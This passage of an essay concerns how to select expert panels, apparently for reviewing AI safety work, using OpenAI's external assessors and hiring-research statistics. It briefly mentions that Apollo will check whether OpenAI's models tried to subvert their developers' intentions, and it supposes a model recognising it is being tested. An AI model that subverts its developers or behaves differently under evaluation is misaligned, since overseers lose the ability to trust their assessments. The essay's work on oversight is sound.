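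OpenAI announced its evaluators on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four research organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's protocols cover the disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes similar limits on Apollo's conversations with staff. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation.

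A company that can approve the individuals who review it can weaken the quality of the judgment by excluding the most sceptical person on a team, even if it doesn't change what the others write. But an organisation's good reputation doesn't guarantee that each of its employees is a good judge, so someone should examine the individuals, preferably someone other than the company under review.

Goodfire's position shows that a conflict of interest can arise without any shareholding. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He still considers all four organisations good choices. On 28 November, he welcomed the programme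 but judged that it gave less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

The agreements could produce evidence about judgment, although the public argument has mostly been about access and the right to publish. Apollo is to assess four specific claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. Later investigators with more data may find an attempt that Apollo missed, or confirm that there was none. If each of Apollo's six team members recorded a sealed probability for each claim before the team agreed on its report, a selector could eventually learn which of the six had been right.

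## Combining the evidence to choose a panel

A selector can collect several kinds of evidence about each of the forty candidates, but all of it is fairly weak. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, standing among peers correlated with accuracy at only about 0.19. Even a volunteer forecaster's accuracy in one season correlated with accuracy in the next at only about 0.45. Combining weak evidence usually works better than relying on the strongest piece, as long as the pieces don't all measure the same thing.

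### What a second signal adds

A signal is any score that correlates with good judgment, such as a test result or a count of nominations. If a signal correlates r with true judgment, and both follow bell curves, the five candidates with the highest scores will be better than the average candidate by about

1.65 × r standard deviations

The 1.65 is how many standard deviations the top eighth of a large group averages above the group's mean on the signal itself. For a group of forty, it is about 1.6.

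The next table applies this to the earlier example, in which ten of the forty candidates have good judgment. The figures are approximate.

| Correlation with true judgment | Average lead of the top five | Good judges among the five | Chance of a majority of good judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0 | 1.25 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 36% |
| 0.39 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 62% |
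| 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 75% |

If k signals each correlate r with judgment and c with one another, their average correlates with judgment at

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

Each score reflects judgment plus other influences, such as lucky questions or a persuasive writing style. Averaging the scores partly cancels these influences when they differ between signals. If two signals each correlate 0.3 with judgment and 0.2 with each other, their average correlates 0.39 with judgment. With five such signals, the correlation rises to 0.5.

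Error that two signals share doesn't cancel when they are combined. Suppose a selector counts nominations and invitations to speak at conferences. Each correlates 0.3 with good judgment, and they correlate 0.8 with each other because both depend on fame. Combined, they would correlate only 0.32 with good judgment. Even a hundred such measures of reputation would give a correlation below 0.34, so a selector who already has one should spend the time on a different kind of evidence.

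Ideally, stronger signals get more weight. Suppose a prediction test correlates 0.45 with judgment, nominations correlate 0.2, and the two correlate 0.1 with each other. An equal average of the two correlates 0.44 with judgment, slightly worse than the test alone, while giving the test nearly three times the weight of the nominations raises the correlation to 0.48. But the selector doesn't know these correlations, and Huang, Broomell and Golman warn in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that a weighting scheme is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. A sensible compromise is to give equal weight to signals that seem about equally informative and leave much weaker ones out of the ranking.

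### What employers achieve

For about a century, psychologists have measured how well hiring methods predict job performance, so their results suggest how accurately a selector can hope to choose. The best-known summary is Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review, the source of the 0.51 correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) that many of the review's figures are too high.

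Employers have already turned some applicants away, so employees differ less than applicants do, and correlations among employees come out too low. Earlier reviews corrected for this, but they took the size of the correction from studies of applicants and applied it to every study. About 80% of the studies had tested existing employees. Employers had almost never used the test in question to hire them, so most of those studies needed little correction.

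| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Intelligence test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

In a work sample test, the applicant does part of the job. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers in a fixed way. For intelligence tests, a newer analysis using only studies from this century found 0.23.

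Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the revision and describe conditions under which studies of existing employees need a large correction. Sackett and colleagues accept that such conditions exist, but think they are rare. The test would have to correlate above 0.7 with whatever the employer originally hired on, and the employer would have to have hired at most one applicant in ten.

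Methods tied to a specific job did better than general measures of ability or personality, which supports testing panel candidates on tasks like the panel's own. However, results varied widely around the averages. The correlation for structured interviews ranged from about 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, probably partly because some employers design the interviews more carefully.

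Combinations of methods predicted performance better than single methods did. Six methods together correlated 0.61 with performance. One of them, a test that asks how to handle situations at work, correlates 0.26 with performance when used alone, but its best weight in the combination was slightly negative (−0.13) because the other five already covered what it measured.

A selector should expect less than 0.61. If the forty candidates are only half as spread out on these measures as ordinary applicants, 0.61 falls to about 0.36. Most of the hiring studies, like the studies of peer opinion, also measured performance only by supervisors' ratings. Reaching 0.4 to 0.5 would be a good result, and would typically produce a panel of five with two or three good judges.

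### A procedure for forty candidates

1. Define the judgments the panel will make. The selector lists the decisions, such as which proposals to fund, whether a result supports its claim and whether a safety argument holds, and sets the weight of each before seeing any scores. Otherwise it is easy to decide afterwards that the favourite's best subject matters most.
2. Use nominations to find candidates. Colleagues may know of a careful reviewer who publishes little. The selector asks nominators from different employers and schools of thought, and adds everyone who has a specific recommendation to the list. Nobody's place in the ranking depends on the number of nominations.
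3. Screen everyone on sealed predictions and seed questions, using the same questions and the same deadline. The selector shrinks the scores towards the average to allow for luck and keeps about fifteen people.
4. Test the fifteen on tasks closer to the panel's work. They read reports, some with planted omissions, rate proposals and predict a fresh set of results. Each also has a structured interview, with questions such as when they last rejected a result they had hoped was true. Someone who hasn't seen the other scores grades the answers.
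5. Have the fifteen rate the same proposals again, some weeks later and in a different order, without saying that they are repeats. This can only detect large inconsistencies. Someone who truly reverses 20% of their verdicts could easily reverse anything from 5% to 35% of thirty.
6. Appoint five people by the weights fixed in advance, and keep scoring them.

The next table gives estimates of the time this takes, using the studies' timings where they exist and marking the guesses. The cognitive tests are the 17-minute selection by Merkle and colleagues. Each prediction takes nine minutes, as it did for the natural language processing researchers. The times for rating and discussing proposals come from Baig and colleagues.

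| Task | Who | Hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Short cognitive tests | All 40 | 0.3 |
| 50 sealed predictions | All 40 | 7.5 |
| 20 seed questions, at nine minutes each (a guess) | All 40 | 3 |
| 50 more sealed predictions | Best 15 | 7.5 |
| 20 reports, half of them flawed, at an hour each (a guess) | Best 15 | 20 |
| 30 proposals, rated twice | Best 15 | 6 |
| Discussing the 30 proposals in pairs | Best 15 | 2 |
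| Structured interview (a guess) | Best 15 | 1 |

Each of the 40 candidates would spend about 11 hours on the first stage, and the 15 finalists would spend another 36.5. The total is about 47 hours for a finalist and 980 hours for the whole group. Paying them $200 an hour would cost about $196,000, not including pay for the people who prepare questions and run experiments. Busy senior researchers may refuse, but serving on the panel will take far more of their time than the test.

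The selector can save time by leaving out tests of producing research, since the panel won't do that work. A good work sample for it can take hours. Anthropic, for example, gave each of the 28 researchers in its comparison with AI systems up to eight hours to develop methods for fixing alignment failures.

Adding a different kind of test is usually a better use of candidates' time than lengthening the first one. Suppose that skill at predicting experiments correlates 0.5 with the judgment a panel needs. With the differences in skill and the amount of luck assumed earlier, a score from 50 predictions would correlate 0.34 with that judgment, and a score from 150 would correlate 0.43. Adding more predictions could never raise the correlation above 0.5. If the selector instead adds a different test that also correlates 0.34 with judgment, and 0.2 with the prediction score, the two scores combined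 would correlate 0.44 with judgment. If the second test takes as long as the first 50 predictions, it gives about the same improvement as 100 more predictions in half the time.

### Scoring members after appointment

Panel members can keep making sealed predictions about the experiments they review, and write down a probability before each discussion. A member who makes ten predictions a month would have made 120 after a year, and about two-thirds of their apparent lead or deficit would then be real. A selector who replaced members after one bad quarter would mostly be reacting to luck.

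A member's own score also doesn't show what that person adds to the group. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* proposes scoring each judge by contribution, the difference between the group's accuracy with and without that judge. In data from 1,233 judges and almost 200 events, giving weight only to judges with positive contributions beat both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy. Suppose four members give an experiment a 50% chance of success, a fifth gives it 90%, and it succeeds. The panel's average is 58%, for a Brier score of 0.18. Without the fifth member the score would have been 0.25, so that person's contribution was 0.07.

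To check whether the entry tests worked, the selector can pay ten or fifteen of the rejected candidates, including some with low scores, to make the same predictions as the panel. Comparing scores with predictions among the five panel members alone would be misleading, because people chosen for their high scores will all have similar scores. In a group selected that strictly, a test that correlated 0.5 with judgment among all forty candidates would correlate only about 0.24. Oh and colleagues have this kind of case in mind. Five people are also far too few to measure a correlation.

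### One judge or several

If the tests identify a clear leader, the selector might consider following only that person's opinion. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, compared this with averaging several opinions. They used 40 sets of laboratory estimates of things such as temperatures and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. The table shows each strategy's error as a share of the average judge's error, so lower is better.

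| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the best judge in the last round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Follow the best judge over the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Average the top few in the last round | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Average the top few over the whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

"The top few" means groups of two to ten, averaged over the possible sizes. In both kinds of data, following the best judge was worse than averaging everyone. The small groups always beat the best judge, but their advantage over averaging everyone was smaller and sometimes could have been due to chance. Following the best judge can fail because past accuracy may not last. For example, the economist whom the *Wall Street Journal* ranked as the most accurate of about 50 in late 2005 came 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation in the next six months.

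These figures come from a manuscript, and Mannes and colleagues published a later version as *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014). *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that in the published paper, the ten economists with the best record over the previous five quarters beat the whole panel, and adding more people made the average worse.

How much averaging helps depends on how far people's mistakes differ. If all members are equally accurate and their errors correlate ρ with one another, the average of k opinions has a typical error of

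√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

times one member's. With ρ = 0.5, the error falls to 87% of one person's for two people, 77% for five and 74% for ten. A single judge would have to be about a quarter more accurate than the typical member to match five people, and the selector would have to know who that judge was. Expanding the panel from five to ten reduces error only slightly. It also means choosing people with lower scores, which cuts the members' average lead from about 0.6 to 0.5 when the evidence correlates 0.39 with judgment.

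The formula also favors people who think differently, but selectors may find that uncomfortable. In ongoing research described by Duke's Fuqua School of Business, participants who saw only consultants' areas of expertise preferred a varied group, while those who saw only the consultants' predictions preferred groups that gave similar answers. A selector who watches candidates discuss a report may likewise be reassured by five people who agree.

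Averaging suits probabilities and ratings, but it's a bad way to handle a flaw that only one person has found. If four members put the chance that a safety argument is wrong at 10%, and a fifth says 70% after noticing that the model could tell it was being tested, the average of 22% hides the panel's most useful information. The panel should therefore require an answer to every specific objection and let members revise their numbers before averaging them.

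Using several readers helps far more with finding flaws than with estimating numbers. The *BMJ*'s reviewers found 29% of a paper's major errors on average. Five readers who each did as well would together find 82% if their misses were independent. The true figure would be lower because some errors are hard for everyone, which is another reason to choose members who miss different things.

### How candidates could game the tests

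Candidates who want a place on the panel will prepare, and Sackett and colleagues note that practice improves scores on work samples and knowledge tests more than on measures of intelligence or personality. They consider this an advantage, since employers can tell applicants how to improve. This is partly true here, because practising asking whether a model could recognise a test makes a candidate a better judge. But learning that the planted error is usually in the methods section only improves the candidate's score.

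Unequal preparation does the most to weaken a test's correlation with judgment. Suppose half of the candidates get coaching in exam technique, which raises their scores by one standard deviation and has nothing to do with their judgment. A test that correlated 0.5 with judgment would then correlate 0.45. Giving every candidate the same practice questions and an explanation of the scoring removes that loss. The real questions should still be unpublished, and candidates should answer them under supervision.

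Ranking researchers by how often colleagues agree with them when they are confident would also reward anyone who claims confidence only in the easiest cases. Baig and colleagues found the most agreement where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion, but one researcher supplied 30 of the 58 such comparisons, another supplied two and three supplied none. A third researcher agreed with colleagues on all seven of their strongly confident comparisons, which someone with a 68% chance of agreeing each time would do about 7% of the time. The ranking would have put that researcher first on the basis of those seven comparisons.

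The selector should require a probability for every question. If someone has to skip a question because they worked at the laboratory concerned, the selector can compare that person with the others on the remaining questions only. The selector should not fill the gap with 50%, because that gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the average on questions where candidates average 0.3.

A proper scoring rule penalises people who say 50% when they know better, but much of a panel's work consists of written opinions, where hedging is harder to stop. A reviewer who always writes that results are "suggestive but need further study" will never be clearly wrong. The selector can require a decision along with the comments, such as whether to deploy the system or fund the proposal on the present evidence, and count unnecessary rejections as well as mistaken approvals. Members also have a reason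 to hedge after appointment, because people are more likely to notice an approval that goes wrong than a good project that the panel delayed.

The second set of predictions gives candidates less reason to exaggerate their confidence, because anyone who got through the first stage by luck would have to be lucky again.

### When the signals disagree

Applying the weights resolves some conflicts between reputation and test scores. Suppose that Olga's reputation is two standard deviations above average, but her prediction test score is half a standard deviation below. Pavel's reputation is half a standard deviation below average, but his test score is one standard deviation above. With the best weights from the earlier example, in which the test correlates 0.45 with judgment and nominations correlate 0.2, Olga's expected lead is 0.1 and Pavel's is 0.36. The selector should choose Pavel, even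 though most people in the field would probably name Olga.

The selector should still find out why colleagues doubt Pavel. If they say only that he isn't a leading figure, nothing changes. If two people independently describe an occasion when he hid a failed experiment, the selector should check their accounts and reject him if they're true. His test scores measure how well he judges research, not whether he reports his conclusions honestly.

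Someone with a strong reputation can also do badly on a short test through bad luck. If the selector doesn't believe Olga's result, the fair response is to give her and everyone else near the cut-off another set of questions. Overruling her score after talking to her would be much like relying on an unstructured interview, which predicts job performance less than half as well as a structured one. It would also favour candidates the selector already liked.

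Averaging a candidate's scores on different tasks can lose information when the scores conflict. One candidate might predict experimental results very well but miss most of the omissions in reports, while another does the reverse. If both were tested on enough questions to rule out luck, the selector can appoint both and rely on each for the task they do well. A candidate who is average at both tasks might have the same total score but contribute less.

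The evidence is hardest to combine when a candidate scores well but disagrees with nearly everyone else. In the example of the false theory that only four of the forty candidates reject, a selector who can't tell who is right and chooses five people without regard to the theory would include no dissenter 57% of the time. If a dissenter did well on the questions that have answers, the selector should consider giving that person a place even if others scored a little higher.

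Giving the fifth place to a dissenter who passed the tests lowers the panel's expected ability only slightly. If the evidence correlates 0.5 with judgment, choosing the eighth-ranked candidate instead of the fifth lowers that member's expected ability by about 0.16 standard deviations and the panel's average by about 0.03. In return, the panel gains someone who will look for assumptions the other four share. If no dissenter passed the tests, the selector should choose the fifth-ranked candidate and ask a dissenter to write objections for the panel to answer.
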